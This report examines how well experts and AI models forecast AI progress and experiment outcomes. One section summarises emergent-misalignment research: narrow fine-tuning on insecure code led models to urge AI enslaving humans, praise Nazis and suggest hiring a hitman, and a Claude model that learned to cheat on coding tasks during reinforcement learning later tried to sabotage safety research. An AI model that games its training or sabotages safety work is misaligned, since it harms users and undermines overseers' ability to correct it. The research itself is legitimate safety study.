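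The experts answered in August and September 2025. A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Semafor reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

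How surprising the event was depends on the forecast. It scores 0.7 bits of surprise under the 60% forecast for 2040, 2.3 bits under the 20% forecast for 2030 and 3.3 bits under the 10% forecast for 2027. The median expert thought the event more likely than not, but expected it much later than it happened.

The 10% figure was also close to a forecast that ignores AI. One problem has been solved in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate of 4% a year, which implies a 9% chance that anyone would solve another between the survey and the end of 2027. However, some experts gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. They may have doubted that official recognition would come in time, rather than that AI could find a proof.

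Experts who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were perhaps 12 to 18 months from solving a Millennium problem. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and his estimate of the date was nearly right, though a different company announced the solution. Experts who gave low probabilities argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts that current AI could not produce.

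Other forecasts were later still. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a combined estimate of 27 years for solving a long-standing problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median of about 2054 from a similar survey in December 2024. The median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

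The panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Its median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, but according to Todd it was 94% by September 2026. In late 2025, the median forecast for scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

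### Later revisions

The panel revised its views only modestly in the months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In April and May 2026, it again answered a question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The scale runs to 10, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

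Experts in the same survey forecast the longest software task that the best model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, although even that scenario underestimated revenue. Company leaders also tended to expect advances too early, and those they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

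### Extending the trend

In some cases, people who extended a trend did better than a forecasting panel. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median forecast for when AI would beat superforecasters was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extended the trend had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

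By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This supports the trend line, but the AI systems had not yet clearly outperformed the superforecasters, and the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024.

Extending a trend also requires choosing a scale, so two people who follow the same trend can disagree widely. Todd, who forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, blames some of these misses on thinking in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. But scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, and adding the same number of points each year would have given too high a forecast for MATH in 2023.

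### Why the 2025 forecasts came closer

The AI Digest forecasters had more data on most benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021, when researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and all had done badly. Epoch AI suggests that poorer data partly explains the larger errors in forecasts of revenue and public opinion. But the median forecast for FrontierMath was the most accurate of all, even though the benchmark was only about a month old when o3 appeared.

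The short horizon probably explains some of the improvement over the 2022 tournament, which asked about events two or three years away. But it doesn't explain the improvement over Steinhardt's contest, whose first deadline was also less than a year away.

The forecasters were also self-selected. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group will tend to forecast well in a year of fast progress, such as 2025. But within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on their benchmark forecasts than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

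The improvement may be smaller than it seems. Hypermind's first MMLU forecast was 11 points too low, a smaller miss than those on Cybench and OSWorld in 2025. The 2021 forecasts look so bad mainly because of one sudden jump on MATH. The comparable jump on FrontierMath came while the AI Digest survey was still open, so later respondents could take it into account.

### Benchmark levels and single experiments

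A forecast of the state of the art is about the best result from many attempts. Suppose 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of passing a certain score this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that the score will be passed while expecting any given team to fail. Failed experiments don't lower the record, so these forecasts are never scored on them.

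The errors are also large compared with the differences that researchers need to predict. The 2025 medians missed by 7 to 20 points on three of the five benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues tested changes to the Transformer at 3 billion parameters, the successful changes raised the average score by only 0.9 to 1.7 points.

Forecasters can predict a score accurately and still be wrong about how models will reach it. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 was close. One of the improvements he considered was training on more mathematical text, but the system that set the record used about 1.5 billion tokens of such text for its extra training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Steinhardt attributed the gain mostly to other causes, including a stronger base model. A team that chose its next experiment by the same reasoning might have spent its time collecting more mathematical text.

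## Tests of predicting single experiments

Since 2025, several groups have directly tested how well people or AI models predict the results of single experiments. They choose a set of experiments, collect predictions for each one, and compare them with the measured results.

### Choosing between two published ideas

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues built an early test of this kind for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to answer forbidden questions, and the task is to predict which did better on most of the benchmarks. Both ideas come from the results of a single conference paper, so the experimental conditions should match. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs was too new to appear in the training data of GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

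The team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. Each researcher judged pairs on their own topic, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a paper search tool. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%.

With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%, and the system's from 50% to 77%. If the two had equal skill and made their mistakes independently, a gap of at least seven pairs would occur by chance about one time in six. The test is better evidence that experts find such pairs very hard than that the system is more accurate than they are.

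The team also picked the best expert on each topic, and these five were right 60% of the time. The team chose them using the same answers that produced this figure, so it is not evidence of skill. If five people each guessed nine pairs by flipping a coin, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

The 45 pairs shown to experts were probably harder than most. The team sampled 6 to 12 per topic and called them challenging. On the full test set, which also covers fields such as computer vision and robotics, the system was right 77% of the time. A system with that accuracy would get 29 or fewer of 45 right only about 4% of the time. Nobody tested experts on the rest of the set, so their 48.9% shouldn't be compared with the system's 77%.

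The scoring was stricter for models than for people. Each model answered every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed each answer at random would score 25%. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but under this scoring rule it may reflect some real knowledge.

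A later study, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* (2026), tested whether models could predict which of two published ideas performed better, using 11,488 pairs from a public collection of benchmark results. Models with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on such pairs, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without fine-tuning. A version trained to explain its choices scored 71.35%.

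It is less clear how well this carries over to unpublished ideas. Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the older ones they compare it with, so a forecaster who can tell which idea is new has a large advantage. Jiaxin Wen's team checked for this and found the system's accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, which is closer to the situation of a researcher deciding what to run. It was right on 63.6% of those comparisons.

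"TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) also asks models to choose between research proposals, using 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts, not with experimental results. A model that disagrees with experts could still be better at predicting results, particularly if experts do no better than chance on close comparisons.

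### Predicting the effect of routine changes

Bansal and colleagues asked five AI models to predict how much a proposed change would alter the score of a working program. The programs came from eight old competitions on the website Kaggle, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares, and each run took at most 15 minutes. Three of the models had written 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable. For each prediction, the models received the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact code changes.

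Claude Opus 5.5's 82% accuracy on the direction of the change is less impressive than it may sound. To get a mix of outcomes, the researchers asked the models for plausible ideas, half meant to improve the score and half meant to make it worse. Someone who knew the intent behind each idea and guessed that it would work would have been right about 74% of the time. The forecasters were not told the intent, but the wording of an idea may have hinted at it. Such hints would be less useful in ordinary research, where almost every idea is meant to help.

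The predictions could be very good when the effect followed from the meaning of the data. In one competition, the program had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. One idea was to tell it whether the giver's name was known, which strongly suggests that somebody gave a pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. But Opus 5.5 was wrong about another idea, which made a dog-breed classifier favor smaller weights at the start. It predicted that the score would fall by 1.29, and the score rose by 1.00.

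Bansal and colleagues concluded that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line that gives the average prediction for each actual outcome, and its slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61.

However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show this pattern. Some of the ideas with the largest gains did well partly for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so the predictions for those ideas will be too low on average. Someone deciding what to run needs the opposite calculation, the average outcome for each prediction. The two slopes are related by

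(slope of predictions on outcomes) × (slope of outcomes on predictions) = *R*²

where *R*² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains. For Opus 5.5, *R*² was 0.49, so the second slope is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When the model predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. The same calculation for the other models gives values below 1 as well:

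| Model | *R*² | Average prediction per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The models' predictions were therefore somewhat too extreme. Shrinking Opus 5.5's predictions by about a fifth would correct for this. The researchers ran each idea only once, and the resulting noise in the outcomes flattens the first slope but does not bias the second.

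If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea will achieve on average 70% of the gain of the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. But accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 for recognizing toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A team starting on an unfamiliar task would not know how accurate the predictions would be.

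Jaffe and Sherburn gave models more information. Their 1,173 experiments came from research projects in progress, and the models could read about earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. Repeating the previous score gives an average error of 0.608, and the lowest error that chance allows is at least 0.211. The best models closed about half of this gap, which puts their error at about 0.41. Predicting the best score so far is a slightly better rule, with an error of 0.561. Measured from there, the models closed about 43% of the gap.

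No people made these predictions, but Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 human experts at designing experiments. At least two experts worked on each of eight tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, and the same AI agent wrote the code for both people and models. To reach the same score, the best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4). Even the best forecasts were still far from the limit set by chance, but someone who can run an experiment and learn from it does not need to predict its result very accurately.

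The best experts had an advantage that matters for prediction, because they first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also stuck to fairly familiar methods. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found tuned, combined and modified versions of known techniques, but no newly invented components.

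Training a model on past runs can make it much better at predicting routine results. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 programs and the results of running them, so that it could predict a new program's printed output, including error messages and the final score. On 1,700 new programs, its predicted score was within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the best general-purpose model. Copying the score of the most similar old program came that close 55.6% of the time, because the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the old ones.

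A margin of 5% is also too wide for many decisions. If a program's real accuracy is 90%, any prediction from 85.5% to 94.5% counts as correct, and many useful improvements are smaller than that margin. Ko and colleagues used the predictions mainly to choose among four candidate programs at each step, which raised an AI agent's average results by up to 22% and reduced the time spent on real runs. The agent still ran any candidate whose predicted score was the best so far.

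### Emergent misalignment

All of these tests depend on someone knowing what to ask, and few people would have thought to ask about a result announced in February 2025. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, meaning that it acted against the interests of the people it was supposed to help. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

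Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight chosen questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. A model trained on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user in the training examples had asked for it, e.g., for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to come from what the code implies about the assistant's intentions, and not from the code alone.

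The team found the effect by accident. According to *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a blog post that collects early reactions, Jan Betley explained that the team had trained the insecure models for a project on whether models can describe their own behavior. The models rated themselves low when asked how well they were aligned with human values, so the team checked whether they were actually misaligned.

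Before publishing, Owain Evans's team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with invented ones. Evans reported that they found the real results "highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the anti-human sentiment". Including invented results was a good precaution because it made it harder for respondents to guess what the team had found. But Evans called it only a "little survey" in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, and neither the interview nor his other account gives the number of respondents. Respondents also rated surprise instead of giving probabilities.

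After the announcement, a number of people on social media said the result was obvious. *Nature*'s reviewers disagreed about how surprising it was, according to the paper's *Peer Review File*. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another thought it "readily explicable", because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that their model still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones. The reviewer's explanation came after the result, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

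Predicting the follow-up results was easier. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that Claude 3.7, in a discussion of further experiments, gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one with only pretraining. The post also quotes the commentator Janus, who expected stronger models to show a stronger effect. Betley and colleagues later found the effect in a base model and a higher rate of it in GPT-4.1. These are two correct predictions out of many that people made at the time, so they don't show how often such predictions come true. They do illustrate how much more forecasters have to reason from once they have seen the main result.

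### Attempts to repeat the result

Other groups have found broad misalignment after narrow training, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the test questions. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was about 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, compared with 20% on their eight chosen questions.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Ed Turner and Anna Soligo (2025) tested nine smaller models from three families. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and every model became misaligned to some degree, at rates of up to 40%. Insecure code was much less effective. It had caused misalignment in the programming version of one Qwen model, at a rate of 6%, but not in the ordinary version.

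A reader said this looked more like a failed replication, since going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is a much smaller step than going from code to murder. Turner and Soligo replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme is still a large step. Both points are reasonable. The evidence for some kind of spread is strong, but the spread from code to everything else, which surprised people most, is less reliable.

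The comparison with requested insecure code has not always replicated either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind of data. Models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on requested insecure code, the reverse of the original result. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) found that even harmless training data could appear to produce the effect in a small model, and argued that the usual scoring method counts some answers it should not.

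More realistic training can also produce the effect. Evans described work at Anthropic in which a Claude model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In the April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) asked whether researchers could predict such behavior instead of discovering it by accident. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since turned this into a test with over 5,000 questions in *Alignment Forecasting*. Each question specifies a model, a set of training data and a kind of misbehavior, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster gives the probability that training on the data will clearly increase that misbehavior. The main test covered the five strongest models, with datasets that were not used to develop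 the forecasting method.

Leading AI models did poorly when asked only for a probability, even though emergent misalignment had been public knowledge for more than a year. The researchers measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehavior increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the models were right 48% to 65% of the time.

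The researchers did better by splitting the problem into parts. An AI agent reads the training data and rates how consistently the data push a model toward the misbehavior and how broadly they encourage misbehavior. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the misbehavior was in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. This method ranked the cases correctly 80% of the time.

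In a sample with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method classified 69.7% of cases correctly, which is clearly better than chance but not enough to replace testing the trained model. In the real test set, misbehavior increased in only about 22% of cases. If the method is equally accurate for both outcomes, misbehavior would increase in about 39% of the cases it flags and about 11% of those it passes. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually improved on multiple-choice tests of misbehavior, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

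Nadaf could also forecast part of the effect from the first step of training, but that requires starting the run.

### How the type of question affects the results

The tests are easier to compare when each result stands next to what a simple rule would achieve.

| Type of question | Best forecaster | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routine change: will it help or hurt? | 82% | 74% (assume it works as intended) |
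| Routine program: score within 5%? | 78% | 56% (copy the most similar program) |
| Close contest: 45 published pairs | 64% | 50% (guess) |
| Close contest: unpublished ideas | 64% | 50% (guess) |
| Known kind of misalignment, new model and data | 70% | 50% (guess) |

Routine changes have the highest scores partly because the simple rules already do well on them and forecasters can draw on many similar cases. Bansal and colleagues cite concurrent work, *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, in which records of past experiments improved predictions. Larger effects are also easier to predict. When Bansal and colleagues left out effects smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, where chance can decide the outcome, all five of their models predicted the direction more accurately.

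In a close contest, researchers have usually already judged both ideas worth testing, so the obvious failures are missing and general knowledge of the field is less useful for telling the two apart. Fine-tuning on past contests improved predictions a great deal, which suggests that useful patterns exist but that neither experts nor general-purpose models apply them reliably.

No comparable score exists for forecasts of new phenomena. The survey on emergent misalignment comes closest, but its respondents only had to judge results that someone had already written down for them. The project that led to the discovery of this effect was originally meant to test whether models trained to write insecure code could report that they did so. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that they could without suspecting that the same models would praise Hitler.

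## Estimating how often results surprise experts

The tests of prediction cover only a few kinds of question, so they don't give an overall rate of surprise. Counting well-known cases such as double descent and grokking would overestimate that rate, because people remember surprising results better than others. Suppose a field produces 1,000 results, and 50 of them (5%) are surprising. If people remember half of the surprising results and 1% of the rest, they remember 25 surprising results and nine or ten ordinary ones. About 72% of the results they remember are then surprising, compared with 5% of all results.

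In general,

odds of surprise among remembered results = true odds × (share of surprises remembered / share of others remembered)

The last factor is 50 in the example. With the same factor, a true rate of 1% would look like 34%, and a true rate of 20% would look like 93%. If people remembered 10% of the ordinary results instead of 1%, the true rate of 5% would look like 21%. The list of famous cases doesn't show how large this factor is, so readers can't work back from the list to the true rate.

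### Fame and citations

There is some evidence that scientists favor surprising work. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how hard over two million abstracts were to predict for language models trained before the papers came out. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had named as surprising were harder to predict. So were award winners among 8,005 conference papers from OpenReview, a peer-review website that many machine learning conferences use. Reviewers also gave higher ratings to less predictable papers, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, depending on the language model.

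In the humanities, the most predictable work was the most celebrated and cited. In other fields, the least predictable papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, and they received fewer citations in the short term. A list based on awards would therefore overstate the rate of surprise, while one based on early citations might understate it. The measure is also indirect, since an abstract can be unusual because of its method or subject even if everyone expected the result.

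Lists of famous results could also contain many surprising results that are false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers in psychology, economics and social science received more citations if they failed to replicate. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) reanalyzed their data and found no relationship in those three fields. Among the machine learning papers that Raff had tried to re-implement, the reproducible ones received more citations. Raff chose many of those papers out of personal interest, but the result suggests that false surprises in machine learning do not generally attract more citations.

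Findings can still change after they become known. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced emergent misalignment and then found that a few well-behaved training examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Most of this quick recovery came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Anyone who had counted the quick recovery as a surprising result would have had to remove it from their count.

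### Missing failures

Unpublished failures have the opposite effect, because they hide disappointments. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) studied research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluids and similar systems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with traditional methods. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of these articles claimed that machine learning was better, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

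Psychology offers a more direct test, because some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its result. The same paper cites a comparison by Scheel and others, which found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 papers accepted in advance. If both groups tested equally promising ideas, a positive result was about 30 times as likely as a negative one to be reported as such in a standard paper. The real factor may be smaller, since researchers may prefer advance acceptance for ideas they doubt.

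Machine learning has few outlets for negative results. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) points to one, the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", which presents unexpected negative results. The workshop's papers would also be a poor basis for estimating how often results surprise experts, because its organizers ask for surprises.

### Hindsight

People who already know a result tend to underestimate how surprising it was. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some accounts also stated an outcome, which was often false. All the students then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Students given no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%.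 For a Gurkha victory, students given no outcome estimated 21.3%, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won estimated 38.4%.

Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds. If the odds double, a result that had a 10% chance beforehand would seem in hindsight to have had an 18% chance, and its surprise would fall from 3.3 bits to 2.5. Anyone counting only results below 10% would also miss a result that had a 6% chance, because it would seem to have had an 11% chance. The distortion may be larger for the most surprising results, since Fischhoff found that reports of unlikely outcomes shifted the odds most.

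FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the study. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. Stronger evidence comes from a wider set of studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it would.

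Slovic and Fischhoff showed in 1977 that hindsight bias also affects judgments of research. People who read the results of an experiment found them less surprising than people who considered the same results hypothetically. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful replication, with 608 participants. But *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) found little hindsight bias in two experiments, perhaps because all participants first had to explain how the study could have turned out differently.

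None of these experiments tested machine learning researchers. The closest case is the reaction to emergent misalignment. Many people called the result obvious, although researchers surveyed before its release had not expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes the commentator Janus as seeing far more claims that results were obvious than predictions made beforehand. It also quotes someone who had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disrupt others unpredictably, and who was still surprised by the result.

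*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they used to think might help. Recording forecasts before the experiment is safer.

### Which experiments people run and score

Researchers usually run an experiment because they are unsure of the result. Suppose they have 1,000 questions and can answer 600 of them with 99% accuracy, so they skip those. They run experiments on the other 400, and their best guess is wrong on 120 of them, or 30%. Across all 1,000 questions, they would be wrong on only 126, or about 13%. The 30% figure is the right one for deciding how many of today's experiments prediction could replace, but it understates how much researchers already know.

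Tests of prediction have the opposite bias when they leave out ties and unclear cases. For example, a question about which of two ideas won on most benchmarks can't include a pair that split the benchmarks evenly. If a forecaster is right on 80% of clear cases and half of unclear ones, and 30% of all cases are unclear, leaving out the unclear cases raises the forecaster's measured accuracy from 71% to 80%.

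Bansal and colleagues left out 19 of their 288 ideas because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. Their best model was 82% accurate on the rest. Including the 19 would have put its accuracy between 77% and 83%, depending on how many it got right. The difference is small, but a researcher planning a large training run also wants to know whether it will finish.

### Separate rates for different questions

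The best evidence that there is no single rate at which results surprise experts comes from outside machine learning. *SciPredict* (2026) tested experts and AI models on the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models 14% to 26%. But experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. On a test with only these two kinds of question, they would score 20% if one question in five were predictable and 42.5% if half were. The models' confidence was a much worse guide to which of their answers were right, so researchers could not safely use the models to decide which experiments to skip.

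The rate also depends on who makes the prediction. Bansal and colleagues asked three models for ideas to improve a program's score. The score improved for 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's ideas, 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. When the models were asked for changes that would make the score worse, 15% to 27% of the ideas improved it.

The following estimates, based on the studies in earlier sections, give the share of cases in which the best guess is wrong. For published improvements, the guess is that the change will also help in someone else's model. For benchmark records, the guess is wrong if the result fell outside a range that was supposed to have an 80% chance of containing it.

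| Question | Estimated misses | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Will a routine change help or hurt? | 18–31% | Half the ideas were meant to hurt, which may have made them easier to judge |
| Which of two publishable ideas will do better? | 23–51% | The highest figure comes from 45 unusually hard pairs |
| Will a published improvement help in another team's model? | 37–71% | The tests included only changes that had already looked promising |
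| Will certain training data increase a known kind of misbehavior? | About 30% | The figure assumes that increases are as common as non-increases |
| Will a benchmark record fall within the forecast range a year later? | 13–30% | The forecasts covered five related benchmarks in a single year |

There is too little evidence to estimate a surprise rate for forecasts of a larger model's loss. Audits of published papers don't provide a rate for re-runs either, because their results vary too much with the definition of success.

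A forecaster can be wrong without being very surprised. If a forecaster is 60% sure that a change will help and it hurts, the result carries only 1.3 bits of surprise. Suppose a result counts as surprising when the forecaster gave it a probability below 10%. On a yes-or-no question, that means the forecaster was more than 90% sure of the wrong answer. Calibrated forecasters who are that sure are wrong less than 10% of the time, so less than 10% of all their results are surprises. Experts who are surprised more often than that on such questions are overconfident, however hard the questions are.

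### Questions nobody asked

An accuracy score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model could score perfectly and still miss an important discovery that nobody thought to ask about.

The accidental discovery of emergent misalignment depended on several such questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team had already trained models to take risks, and those models described themselves as bold. The model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The disturbing answers appeared only when the team moved on to harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

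A forecaster could have correctly predicted the insecure code, the low security rating and the refusal, which would have made further tests seem unnecessary. The follow-up work was not very systematic either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that later studies mostly reported new behaviors as chance discoveries instead of using a common theory to search for them.

Researchers also discovered grokking by accident, after leaving some experiments running for days. If they had relied on a prediction of the final score and skipped the run, they would have missed it. Suppose one run in 2,000 leads to an important accidental discovery. A laboratory that skips 1,000 runs would then have a 39% chance of missing at least one, even if it predicted every score correctly. The real rate is unknown, and it surely depends on how carefully people examine their models. Researchers could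 make up for some of the missed discoveries by running a wide range of unrelated tests on the models they do train.

### Frequency and importance

A common kind of surprise may matter less than a rare one. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that some of the field's best-known surprises, such as double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, have little direct relevance to applications. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could do just as well if trained alone. The original papers on these three topics had over 7,000 citations by June 2025, and 389 papers at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of the topics.

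Double descent generally does not show up in studies of how language models and vision transformers scale, probably because ordinary training methods suppress it. Grokking occurs mostly in small artificial tasks. Lottery tickets do seem to exist in many networks, but the original way of finding one required training the full network first, so it saved no training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, later said he no longer thought people should work on it, though he still saw lessons in it about how to do science.

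Jeffares and van der Schaar do credit all three with indirect benefits. Double descent led researchers to reconsider how models memorize, grokking helped reveal the rounding error in the softmax, and lottery tickets influenced methods for making trained networks smaller. They also warn against explanations that merely fit a known result. As a joke, they "explained" both double descent and grokking by counting the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracked test performance well in both cases, but nobody would expect it to predict anything new.

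However, they chose phenomena that challenge intuition without being prominent in practice, so we can't conclude from their three cases that most surprises are unimportant. In-context learning changed how people use language models, and the success of outcome rewards changed how companies train them. A few results like these could matter more than hundreds of others. Suppose 998 results are worth one unit each and two are worth 500 each. A forecaster who is right about everything except those two is 99.8% accurate, but anyone who skipped all 1,000 experiments and relied on the forecasts instead would lose about half of the total value.

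### Errors over several steps

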